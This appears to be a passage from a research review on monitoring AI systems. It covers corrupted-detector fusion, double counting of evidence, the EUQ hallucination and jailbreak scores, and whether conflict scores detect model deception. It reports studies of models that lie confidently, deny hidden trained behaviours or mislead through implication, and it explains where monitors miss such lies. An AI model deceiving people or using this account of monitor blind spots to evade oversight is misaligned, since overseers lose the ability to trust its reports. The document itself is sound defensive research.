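Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, studied language models that judge network traffic from the reports of four detectors. The models could label each connection as harmless or as one of five types of attack, or abstain and pass the case to a person. Two detectors were almost perfect, a third was right 99.3 per cent of the time, and the fourth was right 81.3 per cent of the time.

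Zhang then corrupted up to three detectors so that they all gave the same wrong label, reporting attacks as harmless and harmless traffic as an attack. The false reports had the same confidence as the detectors' correct ones, so it was impossible to tell from a single report whether it was false.

The proposed defence, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), works in four steps.

1. **Vote.** Give each detector one vote and ignore its stated confidence.
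2. **Measure conflict.** Calculate the share of detectors whose reports don't fit the leading label.
3. **Check independently.** Compare the raw traffic with labelled examples from the past and find the type it most resembles.
4. **Accept or escalate.** Accept the leading label if the conflict is at most 0.25 and the check agrees. Otherwise, pass the case to a fixed rule or a language model.

The fixed rule takes the two labels with the most votes and chooses the one the check favours. If the check supports neither, the rule abstains. The table shows accuracy when the same detectors stayed corrupted over a whole block of traffic, with abstentions counted as errors.

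| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Vote weighted by past accuracy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| The same vote, with the check as a fifth voter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Language model alone (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Language model alone (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| CAV with the fixed rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
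| CAV with Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The weighted vote corrects each detector by its measured record, as the previous section recommended. It works well with one corrupted detector but fails with three, because a detector's record is useful only while its behavior stays the same. Updating the record from how often the detectors agree can make the results worse. When two detectors were persistently corrupted in the same way, a standard method for doing this rated them as almost perfectly reliable.

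CAV's own conflict measure can show that detectors disagree, but not which ones are right. With four detectors, the conflict is 0.25 whether one report is false or three are. If all four are false, the detectors agree and the conflict is zero. The degree of conflict κ has the same symmetry when the detectors report with equal strength. In Zhang's tests, the fixed rule made exactly the same decisions at every conflict threshold from 0 to 0.5.

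The accuracy came from the independent check, which alone was right in almost every case. An operator with such a good check wouldn't need the detectors. Zhang therefore repeated the tests with mislabelled examples, which lowered the check's accuracy to between 0.59 and 0.90. With no more than one corrupted detector, CAV then did about as badly as the check, because it let the check overrule correct detectors. Using the check as a fifth voter instead kept accuracy at 0.98 or higher, but CAV was still better with two or three corrupted detectors.

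The language models also abstained too often when detectors disagreed in the ordinary way. On 300 connections where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, the weighted vote was at least 99 per cent accurate, but Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 63 per cent. When Zhang raised the stated confidence of a single corrupted detector from 0.5 to 0.99, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 13 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. It rarely adopted the false label, so the detector's higher confidence mainly created more work for people.

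The models did not always use better evidence correctly. In an earlier version of CAV, they adopted the corrupted label in 307 escalated cases. The check favoured the right label in all of them, but 88 per cent of the models' explanations cited the check as support for the wrong label.

These are small open-weight models from 2024, and stronger ones may weigh the reports better. The corruption was also fairly simple. An attacker who disguised the traffic itself could mislead both the detectors and the check, since most of them use the same raw data.

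### Counting the same evidence more than once

Repeated evidence can mislead a monitor even when no source has been corrupted. Suppose three probes each give "safe" a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, and a separate detector gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Dempster's rule multiplies the three probes' odds, giving 12.7 to 1 for "safe". This outweighs the detector's odds, so the combined probability of "unsafe" is 0.41.

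But if the probes read the same activations and always make the same mistakes, they amount to a single report. Counting that report once gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.79. Counting every probe separately also raises κ from 0.66 to 0.94, so the operator would see the wrong verdict and a stronger conflict alarm, although the extra probes added no information.

Systems built from language models can easily count repeated evidence as independent. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) combines claims from documents that a model has retrieved. It can assign conflict between the claims to the frame instead of normalising it away, which deals with one known fault. However, passages that make the same claim reinforce each other, so five websites that reprint one press release would count as five independent sources unless something removes the copies first.

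*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines beliefs from several language models that debate a question. Each model's beliefs about the others depend on how similar their answers are. The similarity between models A and B therefore enters the beliefs of both, and Dempster's rule combines the two sets as if they were independent. The result only affects how much randomness each model uses in its next answer. The program that makes this adjustment is trained, so it may learn to compensate for this repeated evidence, which an alarm with a fixed threshold could not do.

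### When counting each source once also hurts

An obvious remedy is to count each source only once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out exactly when this helps. They created 2,976 small problems in which two sources each give three reports on whether a hidden fact is true. Each report has a 65 per cent chance of being right.

Each source has a hidden value that matches the fact with probability a, and each of its reports reverses that value with probability e. The researchers changed a and e together to vary how strongly a source's reports depend on each other without changing their accuracy. They measured this dependence by δ, the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. The reports err independently at δ = 0 and are identical at δ = 1.

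Shao and colleagues knew how the reports arose, so they could calculate the correct probability for every pattern of reports. They compared these probabilities with the results of three simple rules. The table shows the mean squared error of each rule and how many independent reports three agreeing reports are worth.

| Dependence δ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Count every report | Keep each source's first report | Keep each source's majority |
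|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the first report is exactly right when the later reports are copies. But at δ = 0.3, it does worse than counting everything, because the second and third reports still contain useful information. The majority rule does much better at that level. It also counts a source whose reports all agree only once, but when the reports split two to one, it gives the majority side the weight of one report, which is correct whenever δ is below 1.

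The cautious rule, which keeps the strongest piece of evidence for each answer, would handle a split source badly because it would keep one report on each side, and the two would cancel out. Shao and colleagues list this rule among those they still want to test.

We can also use their figures for reports that are right 70 per cent of the time to recalculate the example with three probes. If we treat each probe as such a report, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.41 at δ = 0, 0.69 at δ = 0.3, 0.75 at δ = 0.6 and 0.79 at δ = 1. In this case, even moderate dependence changes the verdict, and counting the probes once gives a much more accurate probability than counting them three times.

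Engineers can estimate δ for their own detectors from labelled answers. If two detectors are each right 70 per cent of the time, both are right on 49 per cent of answers when they are independent, 55 per cent when δ = 0.3, and 70 per cent when they are copies. As with discounts, an estimate from past answers may not hold for a new kind of attack.

Shao and colleagues also gave the problems to language models, with the values of a, e and δ in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found the correct probability almost every time without further help. When the researchers told them to use only the first report from each source, they always did, and their mean squared error at δ = 0 rose from almost zero to 0.044. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports. The instruction made its answers less accurate at δ = 0 and 0.3 but more accurate at 0.6 and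 1.

GPT-6 Luna's results show that how often a model follows an instruction is a poor measure of success. Without the instruction, its answers stayed too close to the starting probability. With the instruction, at δ = 0, it gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 problems, yet its error fell by 0.014. A vaguer note, which explained that copies of a report add no evidence while different reports from one source may add some, did almost no harm to any of the four models.

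Real monitors rarely know how their evidence arose, so these results come from a favourable case. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers withheld a, e and δ and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. With the full information, both had matched it in all 998. At least some of that drop is due to the missing numbers, since no model could calculate the exact answer without them.

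### Are the features of one layer distinct sources?

The features that EUQ combines aren't distinct, because they all come from the same picture and the same earlier layers. As the example of two near-copies showed, this doesn't make the model's answer worse, because training adjusts all the coefficients together.

Three separately trained probes lack this safeguard because each outputs its full evidence, regardless of the others' outputs. An engineer can add the safeguard by training a small classifier on the probes' outputs. If the three probes were identical, the classifier would learn to give them the combined weight of one probe.

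Overlap also means that a feature's weight can't be interpreted on its own. Suppose two features are exact copies and jointly justify a weight of 2 for "yes". Training might give each a weight of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but either copy alone would justify the full weight of 2, or a probability of 0.88. Training fits only their sum, so the individual weights need not be meaningful, yet the conflict score depends on them.

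The multi-view experiments have an advantage because the researchers added the contradictions themselves, so they know which samples contain them. Each view also has its own network, trained to recognise the class from that view alone. A similar test for EUQ would replace some of a model's features for one picture with those it computes for another, then check whether the conflict score (CF) rises. The test should also include swaps between pictures with the same correct answer. If CF rose just as much for those swaps, the cause would be the unusual mixture of features and not contradictory evidence.

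## How well conflict and ignorance scores catch hallucinations and unsafe outputs

Huang and colleagues base their case for EUQ on how well its scores rank answers, and they did not run a swap test of this kind. In their experiments, wrong or unsafe answers tended to have a higher conflict score (CF) and ignorance score (IG) than good ones. EUQ's average results are impressive, but most of its lead over other methods comes from tests in which the right answer was always "yes".

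### The models, the data and the marking

The four models were DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and MoF-7B, all of them small. Each model received four kinds of difficult input.

| Group | Inputs | What counted as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | questions about objects (POPE) and about relations between objects (R-Bench) | the reference answer |
| Jailbreak | 1,000 pictures and prompts designed to elicit harmful text; 1,800 photographs with a wrong label written on them | a harmless response; the true label |
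| Adversarial | 400 images with small changes designed to mislead the model | "yes" to a question that names the true object |
| Unfamiliar | 1,300 blurred, noisy or pixelated pictures, or pictures in the style of a painting | "yes" to a question that quotes the true caption |

The 1,000 harmful prompts are jailbreaks in the usual sense, attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse. The 1,800 photographs test whether a written word can make the model misidentify an object, which the results also count as a jailbreak even though it isn't an unsafe output.

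A classifier from the HarmBench safety test judged the responses to harmful prompts. For all other prompts, an answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the wording of the reference answer, was above 0.5. This is risky for short answers. If the reference is "yes" and the model writes "Yes, there is", the usual version of ROUGE-L gives exactly 0.5, and the answer counts as wrong. A conflict or ignorance score that only rose with answer length could therefore appear to detect hallucinations.

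Huang and colleagues compared EUQ with five other methods. Self-consistency and semantic entropy compare ten sampled answers. The comparison also included predictive entropy, both with and without a correction for answer length. HiddenDetect, designed to detect jailbreaks, checks the model's hidden layers for signs of refusal.

### Where EUQ's lead comes from

The table shows the average AUROC over the four models.

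| Group | CF | IG | Predictive entropy | Length-corrected entropy | HiddenDetect | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 | 0.697 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Jailbreak | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.722 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.668 |
| Adversarial | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.678 | 0.650 | 0.636 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.585 | 0.561 |
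| All | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.701 | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.626 | 0.624 |

Overall, CF scores 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points, higher than the best other method. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues call this a relative improvement of up to 10.5 per cent, but the improvement relative to that method's 0.707 is about 15 per cent.

The size of the lead varies widely. CF beats the best rival by only 0.019 on hallucinations and 0.005 on jailbreaks. The better of EUQ's two scores leads by 0.144 on adversarial pictures and 0.254 on unfamiliar ones.

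The questions in those last two groups have a serious flaw, because the correct answer was always "yes". The researchers asked whether each adversarial image showed its true object and whether each unfamiliar picture matched its true caption. A program that ignored the picture and flagged every "no" would therefore have an AUROC of 1.

CF and IG come from the same features that produce the answer, so their values may well differ between "yes" and "no". That difference alone could produce a high AUROC, even if the scores had no connection to conflict or ignorance. Entropy doesn't have this advantage because it depends on how spread out the probabilities are, not on which word is most likely. The test on mislabelled photographs has a similar problem if the researchers used the prompt as printed, which always lists the true label as option (a).

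This evidence doesn't prove that EUQ was only distinguishing the two words, but that would explain why IG reached 0.999 on unfamiliar pictures for two of the models, which is unusually high for a single number computed without training. Naming a wrong object or caption in half of the questions would show whether EUQ was doing more than that.

Huang and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of flags that are correct at each catch rate. These figures are hard to trust because, on Qwen's answers about unfamiliar pictures, CF and IG have almost the same AUROC (0.996 and 0.997) but very different AUPRs (0.994 and 0.701). About 27 per cent of those answers were right, and when neither right nor wrong answers are rare, a score that ranks them almost perfectly should have an AUPR close to 1.

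### Is hallucination conflict, and unfamiliarity ignorance?

Huang and colleagues conclude from the averages that hallucinations mostly reflect conflict and failures on unfamiliar inputs mostly reflect ignorance. The averages support this, but the results for individual models are less consistent. On InternVL2.5's hallucinations, CF scored 0.611, well below IG (0.768) and predictive entropy (0.755).

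The appendix to the paper separates mistakes about objects from mistakes about relations, such as who is wearing a jacket.

| Model | Objects: CF | Objects: IG | Relations: CF | Relations: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.776 | 0.962 | 0.518 | 0.596 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.908 | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.576 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.860 | 0.691 | 0.593 | 0.840 |
| MoF-7B | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.672 | 0.673 |

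IG did better than CF in five of these eight comparisons, CF did better in two, and they tied in one. For relations, CF averaged 0.571, not far above guessing, and IG did better on every model, although only by 0.001 on MoF. The idea that "hallucination is conflict" therefore fits the mistakes Qwen and InternVL made about objects, but it fits little else in the table.

Hallucinations can also arise when a picture contains less usable information. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), adding speckled noise to pictures turned 40.9 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers about objects' attributes into wrong ones. We expect such noise to weaken the evidence rather than supply good evidence for a different answer.

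The other half of the claim has mixed support. On unfamiliar pictures, IG's average lead over CF is 0.054, but almost all of it comes from DeepSeek, where IG scored 0.999 and CF 0.809. The two scores were nearly equal on Qwen and InternVL. The test also compared only right and wrong answers about unfamiliar pictures, with no familiar ones included, so it can't show that unfamiliar pictures produce more ignorance.

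A smaller experiment in the appendix is more convincing. Huang and colleagues trained one simple image classifier on handwritten digits and another on traffic signs, then showed both pictures of clothing. IG separated the clothing from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.995 for both classifiers, compared with 0.972 and 0.944 for CF. CF did better on adversarial images, with 0.935 and 0.962 compared with 0.701 and 0.894 for IG. These results are decent evidence that IG responds to unfamiliar inputs, at least in a small classifier. But an ordinary method, comparing five separately trained networks, came close to IG on the clothing (0.985 and 0.969) and did about as well as CF on the adversarial images.

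### Unsafe outputs

For jailbreaks, CF averaged 0.757, but its scores ranged from 0.886 on MoF to 0.535 on Qwen, where HiddenDetect scored 0.842. A plausible reason for a conflict score to do poorly here is that a model that an attack has fooled completely may comply without any internal conflict, while one that recognises the request as harmful may have some conflict between complying and refusing. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

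When Huang and colleagues split the jailbreaks for Qwen by format, CF scored 0.920 on open-ended prompts and 0.997 on fixed-choice questions, but only 0.535 on the whole set. IG scored 0.862 and 0.872 on the two formats, but only 0.541 on the whole set.

A difference in scale between the two formats could produce this drop. Suppose bad open-ended answers score 0.2 and good ones 0.1, while bad fixed-choice answers score 0.9 and good ones 0.8. Within each format, every bad answer scores above every good one. But every bad open-ended answer scores below every good fixed-choice answer, so if most bad answers are open-ended and most good ones are fixed-choice, the overall AUROC can fall below 0.5. An operator would then need a separate threshold for each format, because a single threshold would mostly separate fixed-choice questions from open-ended ones.

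### Larger models

On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters as the 7B version, most of EUQ's advantage disappears.

| Group | CF | IG | Predictive entropy | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.817 | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.622 |
| Jailbreak | 0.640 | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.854 |
| Adversarial | 0.759 | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.823 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.613 |
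| Average | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.720 | 0.728 |

CF's overall lead shrinks from 0.105 to 0.009, and IG falls behind both predictive entropy and HiddenDetect. Huang and colleagues call these results largely consistent with those from the small models. That is fair for hallucinations, where CF is still the best score, but not for unfamiliar pictures, where CF is now slightly ahead of IG and IG is level with entropy.

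Model size doesn't have a simple effect either. In the Qwen family, IG's average fell steadily from 0.862 at 3 billion parameters to 0.588 at 32 billion, while CF's was highest at the middle size. In the DeepSeek family, CF scored 0.837 on the smallest model, 0.548 on the next and 0.681 on the largest. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models make obvious errors, medium ones make subtler errors, and large ones make so few that the remaining errors stand out. This fits the DeepSeek figures but not CF's results on Qwen. An engineer who wants to use EUQ on a new model should expect to retest it from scratch. Nobody has published results for a model close to the current frontier.

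### The earlier monitor on PRE-HAL

The 2025 monitor, which used only conflict, was tested on a harder benchmark. Huang and colleagues built this benchmark, called PRE-HAL, from multiple-choice questions with two to four options. The questions cover perception and reasoning, and some ask about things unlikely to appear in any picture, such as a "sand monkey". People checked every entry.

The three models hallucinated on 14 to 24 per cent of the questions. Reasoning about relations was the hardest category, with error rates of about 50 per cent for two of the models. The next table shows how well various scores detected the errors.

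| | LLaVA-v1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | mPLUG-Owl3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of conflict | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| AUROC of self-consistency | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of answer length | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| AUROC of summed log-probability, as published | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| The same with its sign reversed | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Hallucinations that conflict catches at 8% false alarms | 18% | 21% | 16% |

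Huang and colleagues report that conflict scores beat every other method that needs neither repeated answers nor a second model. The lead over the next best method was 4, 10 and 7 points on the three models. On all three, that method was simply counting the tokens in the answer.

The comparison is also unfair to one baseline, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. This sum is high when the model is confident, so a low value should raise suspicion. The researchers treated a high value as the warning sign, which is why its AUROC was far below 0.5. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.24 into 0.76. With this correction, the sum, which almost any open model can provide, clearly beats conflict on two of the models and comes within 0.01 of it on the third.

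Conflict scores caught only one in five hallucinations, but that is about twice as many as random flagging would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. They were fairly good at detecting mistakes about whole scenes, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.71.

### A later test by other researchers

Among the studies discussed here, only Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) tested EUQ independently, in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*. They collected 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and added 1,600 human-written answers with deliberate mistakes. Three people marked the exact words in each answer that the picture did not support. A detector then had to find those words, which is harder than ranking whole answers.

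EUQ did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for HalluShift++, a detector that the researchers adapted and trained for this task. EUQ flagged 17 to 22 per cent of the hallucinated tokens. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it also flagged 12 to 15 per cent of the sound ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of hallucination.

This test doesn't replicate the original experiment, because Huang and colleagues average EUQ's scores over a whole answer, which may smooth out noise in individual tokens. HalluShift++ also had an advantage because it was trained and EUQ wasn't. Still, Huang and colleagues illustrate their method with a map of the suspicious words in an answer, and these results suggest that operators shouldn't rely on such maps.

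*ERA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions with the help of retrieved documents. The system builds one mass function from the model's own knowledge and another from the documents, and treats a high degree of conflict (κ) between them as a sign of hallucination. The model's knowledge and the documents are much better candidates for distinct sources than the features of one layer.

The choice of hypotheses can cause false alarms. Evidence from each source can count toward "supported" or "unsupported", and "unsupported" includes cases in which the source has no relevant information. κ can therefore be high when a document answers a question that the model has no information about, even though the two don't contradict each other. Retrieval is most useful in these cases. Assigning the model's ignorance to the whole frame, rather than to "unsupported", would avoid the false alarm.

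### Detectors that use no belief functions

Tests of simpler scores help to judge the baselines that EUQ beat. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on twelve vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the best method depends on the length of the answer.

| Method | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
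|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy (ten sampled answers) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0.1, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability, so entropy is close to zero even when the model is uncertain. Running the model a second time at a temperature of 1 raised entropy's AUROC on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. Huang and colleagues used 0.1 for the first of their sampled answers. If they also measured entropy at that setting, they compared EUQ with a needlessly weak version of entropy.

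Short answers also put sampling at a disadvantage. Seifi and colleagues found that ten answers to a multiple-choice question usually fell into only one or two clusters of meaning, which leaves little disagreement to measure. Most questions in the EUQ experiments were multiple-choice. Sampling did best overall on long answers, where CF and IG have hardly been tested. For the largest models, however, asking the model whether its answer was true worked better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy.

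There is still a good argument for looking inside the model. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) asked text-only models questions about passages that contradict themselves. On Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 and predictive entropy 0.51, so neither was better than guessing. The contradictions made the model wrong without making its answers vary. A score that combines token probabilities with the model's attention to the passage reached 0.72. Semantic entropy worked best when the model lacked knowledge, for example on questions about things that don't exist.

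So contradictory evidence and missing evidence seem to need different detectors, much as EUQ's designers assume. But Hajji and colleagues didn't test EUQ, and they chose one setting of their own method to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks. Running CF on their contradictory passages would directly test whether CF measures conflict.

Conflict between a picture and its accompanying text may be harder to detect. In *VLM-UQBench*, a probe trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.90 for uncertainty due to the picture and 0.89 for uncertainty due to the question, but only 0.54 for uncertainty due to the two together. This last kind was the hardest to detect on eight of the nine models, and it is also where a working conflict score would be most useful.

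### Errors that cause no conflict

A conflict score can't detect a mistake that the model has no evidence against. Suppose a picture shows a dining table and no chairs, but every relevant feature supports "yes, there is a chair" because tables and chairs often appear together. The evidence is wrong but consistent, so the conflict score (CF) is zero. The ignorance score (IG) may also be low, because the model isn't short of evidence.

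Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) found this limit with a different method in *D-Score*. Their score counts how many separate directions a model's internal states spread across as it reads a text. They reasoned that a false claim should add directions if the model also represents information that contradicts it. On two collections of annotated texts, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67 for three language models. At a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, the score caught 12 to 18 per cent of hallucinations. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results from the best layer for each model.

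Raimondi and colleagues then asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination, and kept only the hallucinations it identified. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B but hardly changed for the other two models. The rise fits the idea that the method had been missing hallucinations the model couldn't identify. They conclude that a large part of their detector's errors occur because the models can't identify false claims, but only the Llama-3-8B result really supports this.

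A better rule for combining the features would not help with such errors. The monitor needs a source outside the model's own evidence, such as a retrieved document or a second model that examines the picture separately.

### From a ranking to an alarm

Huang and colleagues report EUQ's results at a fixed threshold only for hallucinations by the 72B model. They chose the threshold that maximised the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gave CF a precision of 0.929, a recall of 0.885, an accuracy of 0.851 and an F1 of 0.907.

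These figures are consistent with each other only if about 82 per cent of the answers were "positives", and calling every answer positive would then have given an F1 of 0.90. The positives were probably the sound answers, because the 72B model is unlikely to have hallucinated on 82 per cent of the questions when the 7B version answered 73 per cent of them correctly. If so, CF caught about 70 per cent of the hallucinations and flagged about 12 per cent of the sound answers. That is useful and far better than the result on PRE-HAL, although the operator would need labelled answers to find the right threshold.

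A threshold chosen on some questions may not work on others. Seifi and colleagues chose one threshold for each model and method using a mixture of question types, then applied it to every type. The best single method, kernel language entropy, correctly identified whether an answer was right or wrong 70 per cent of the time. The models were right 61 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer would have scored 61 per cent.

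Seifi and colleagues also measured the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below 20 per cent. With the best single method, the average was 46 per cent. A perfect ranking would let a model with 61 per cent accuracy answer about 76 per cent. Choosing the method by answer length and flagging abstentions improved the results a little, but the researchers conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment.

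False alarms matter even more for unsafe outputs, which are usually much rarer than hallucinations. Suppose a monitor caught 70 per cent of unsafe answers and flagged 12 per cent of safe ones, as CF probably did for hallucinations. If one answer in a thousand were unsafe, there would be about 170 false alarms for every unsafe answer caught. Blocking every flagged answer would make the model very annoying to use. If the operator used the raw κ instead of CF, saturation would cause more false alarms, because the monitor would also flag confident answers that had some evidence against them.

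EUQ could still be useful as the first stage of a two-stage monitor like the one Google DeepMind tested for Gemini. CF takes little compute, so an operator could score every answer and send the highest-scoring tenth to a slower, more accurate judge. The operator should first check on their own data whether CF finds more of the bad answers than entropy or summed log-probability, which take even less compute.

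## Whether conflicting evidence reveals deception

There seems to be no published test of a belief-function monitor on deception, although deception looks like an ideal case for a conflict score. A deceptive model has the right answer and gives another, whereas a hallucinating model has misread the right answer or never had it. In deception, the truth and the statement therefore contradict each other inside one model. Huang and colleagues did not test EUQ on deception. Wu and colleagues list uses of Dempster–Shafer theory with language models, including detecting hallucinations, retrieving documents and combining judges' verdicts, but not detecting lies. The available evidence comes from token probabilities, models' reports about their own answers, and probes.

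### Lies, mistakes and reflexes

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a broader test that doesn't require intent, under which a model lies if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) also separates lies from hallucinations. All three require the model to represent the truth and state something else, so a sincere mistake isn't deception, even if it's harmful.

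The words of an answer don't show whether it is deceptive. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, but it may also have come to believe the claim or learned to produce it as a reflex. Smith and colleagues add that a model playing a liar in a story may not intend to mislead anyone, and that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

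Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for signs of hidden beliefs in unrelated tasks. They trained one model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model used feminine forms, which is decent evidence that its denial was a lie.

### What the conflict score should do if the model is lying

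Suppose a model with a hidden goal answers "No" when a user asks whether it has one. The argument for a conflict signal is that the model's representation of the truth still pushes towards "Yes". Some features then oppose the answer, so the conflict score (CF) should be higher than for an honest "No". The ignorance score (IG) should stay low because the model doesn't lack information.

The argument against expecting conflicting evidence to reveal deception is that the output layer only selects the next token. If earlier layers have already determined that the model will lie, every relevant feature at the output layer may support "No". The model may still represent the truth in directions that the output layer multiplies by almost zero, but that representation would add almost nothing to CF, however active it was.

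| Answer | If the truth still affects the output layer | If earlier layers have settled the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | CF high, IG low | CF low, IG low |
| Honest answer in the same words | CF low, IG low | CF low, IG low |
| Honest answer despite pressure to lie | CF high, IG low | CF low, IG low |
| Guess | IG high | IG high |

The third row is a problem even if the argument for a conflict signal is right. A model that resists pressure to lie also has evidence on both sides, so CF might detect the pressure rather than the lie.

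A confident lie is difficult to detect as well. With only two possible answers, the formulas from the earlier sections give these values:

| Evidence for "no" | Evidence for "yes" | Probability of "no" | κ | CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.9996 | 0.39 |

CF is large only when the model nearly told the truth. In the second row, the suppressed truth shows clearly in κ but barely in CF.

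Some deception involves no false statement, so the evidence may not conflict over any token. In one test scenario, a model had to sell a counterfeit luxury product. It proposed describing the product's luxurious look without naming a brand, so that customers would draw the wrong conclusion themselves.

### How confident models are when they deceive

That scenario comes from *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether models express or have confidence in their deceptive answers. The paper tested three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) on 734 prompts from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime contains ethically charged choices between two options, while DeceptionBench and MASK pressure models to mislead.

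The five system prompts differed in whether they called for a correct answer and in how persuasive the answer should be. After each answer, the model rated its belief (how likely the answer was to be true) and its commitment (how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged). A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the response was deceptive. Its labels matched people's fairly well, with an F1 of 0.92 for deceptive responses, but it agreed with three other AI judges on only 70 to 82 per cent of responses.

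Under a neutral prompt, Qwen was deceptive in 47 per cent of its DeceptionBench responses. Its average belief was 0.35 for the deceptive responses and 0.81 for the rest, but commitment differed much less, at 0.56 and 0.74. When the researchers asked Qwen to give false answers with maximum certainty on ThoughtCrime, its commitment to its deceptive answers rose to 0.85 while belief stayed at 0.05. So a model can show strong commitment to an answer it rates as almost certainly false.

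The next table shows how well several scores separated deceptive responses from others when the prompt hadn't asked for anything false. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
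| Low token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Commitment minus belief, a simple measure of conflict between two reports, did worse than belief alone every time. Token probability, the only score here that comes from the output layer during the answer, was weak in three of the four comparisons. These results count against the conflict argument, but not decisively, because CF can differ between answers with the same probabilities, and the token probabilities were averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning and the ratings.

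On ThoughtCrime, the average probability of Qwen's final-answer tokens fell from 0.97 under the neutral prompt to 0.85 when the prompt asked for a plain falsehood, which is the hesitation expected from the conflict argument. But the average hardly changed for GPT-OSS (0.975 to 0.967) or GLM (0.942 to 0.946). These figures compare different prompts rather than lies and honest answers to the same prompt, so even Qwen's drop may have another cause.

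A model's low belief in its own answer is the best signal of deception in the table, but the model rates its belief just after writing the reasoning that the judge reads. If that reasoning calls the answer false, the low rating and the judge's verdict may both reflect it. Asad and colleagues therefore showed each answer to the same model in a new conversation. Average belief was still only 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers from Qwen and GLM, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers.

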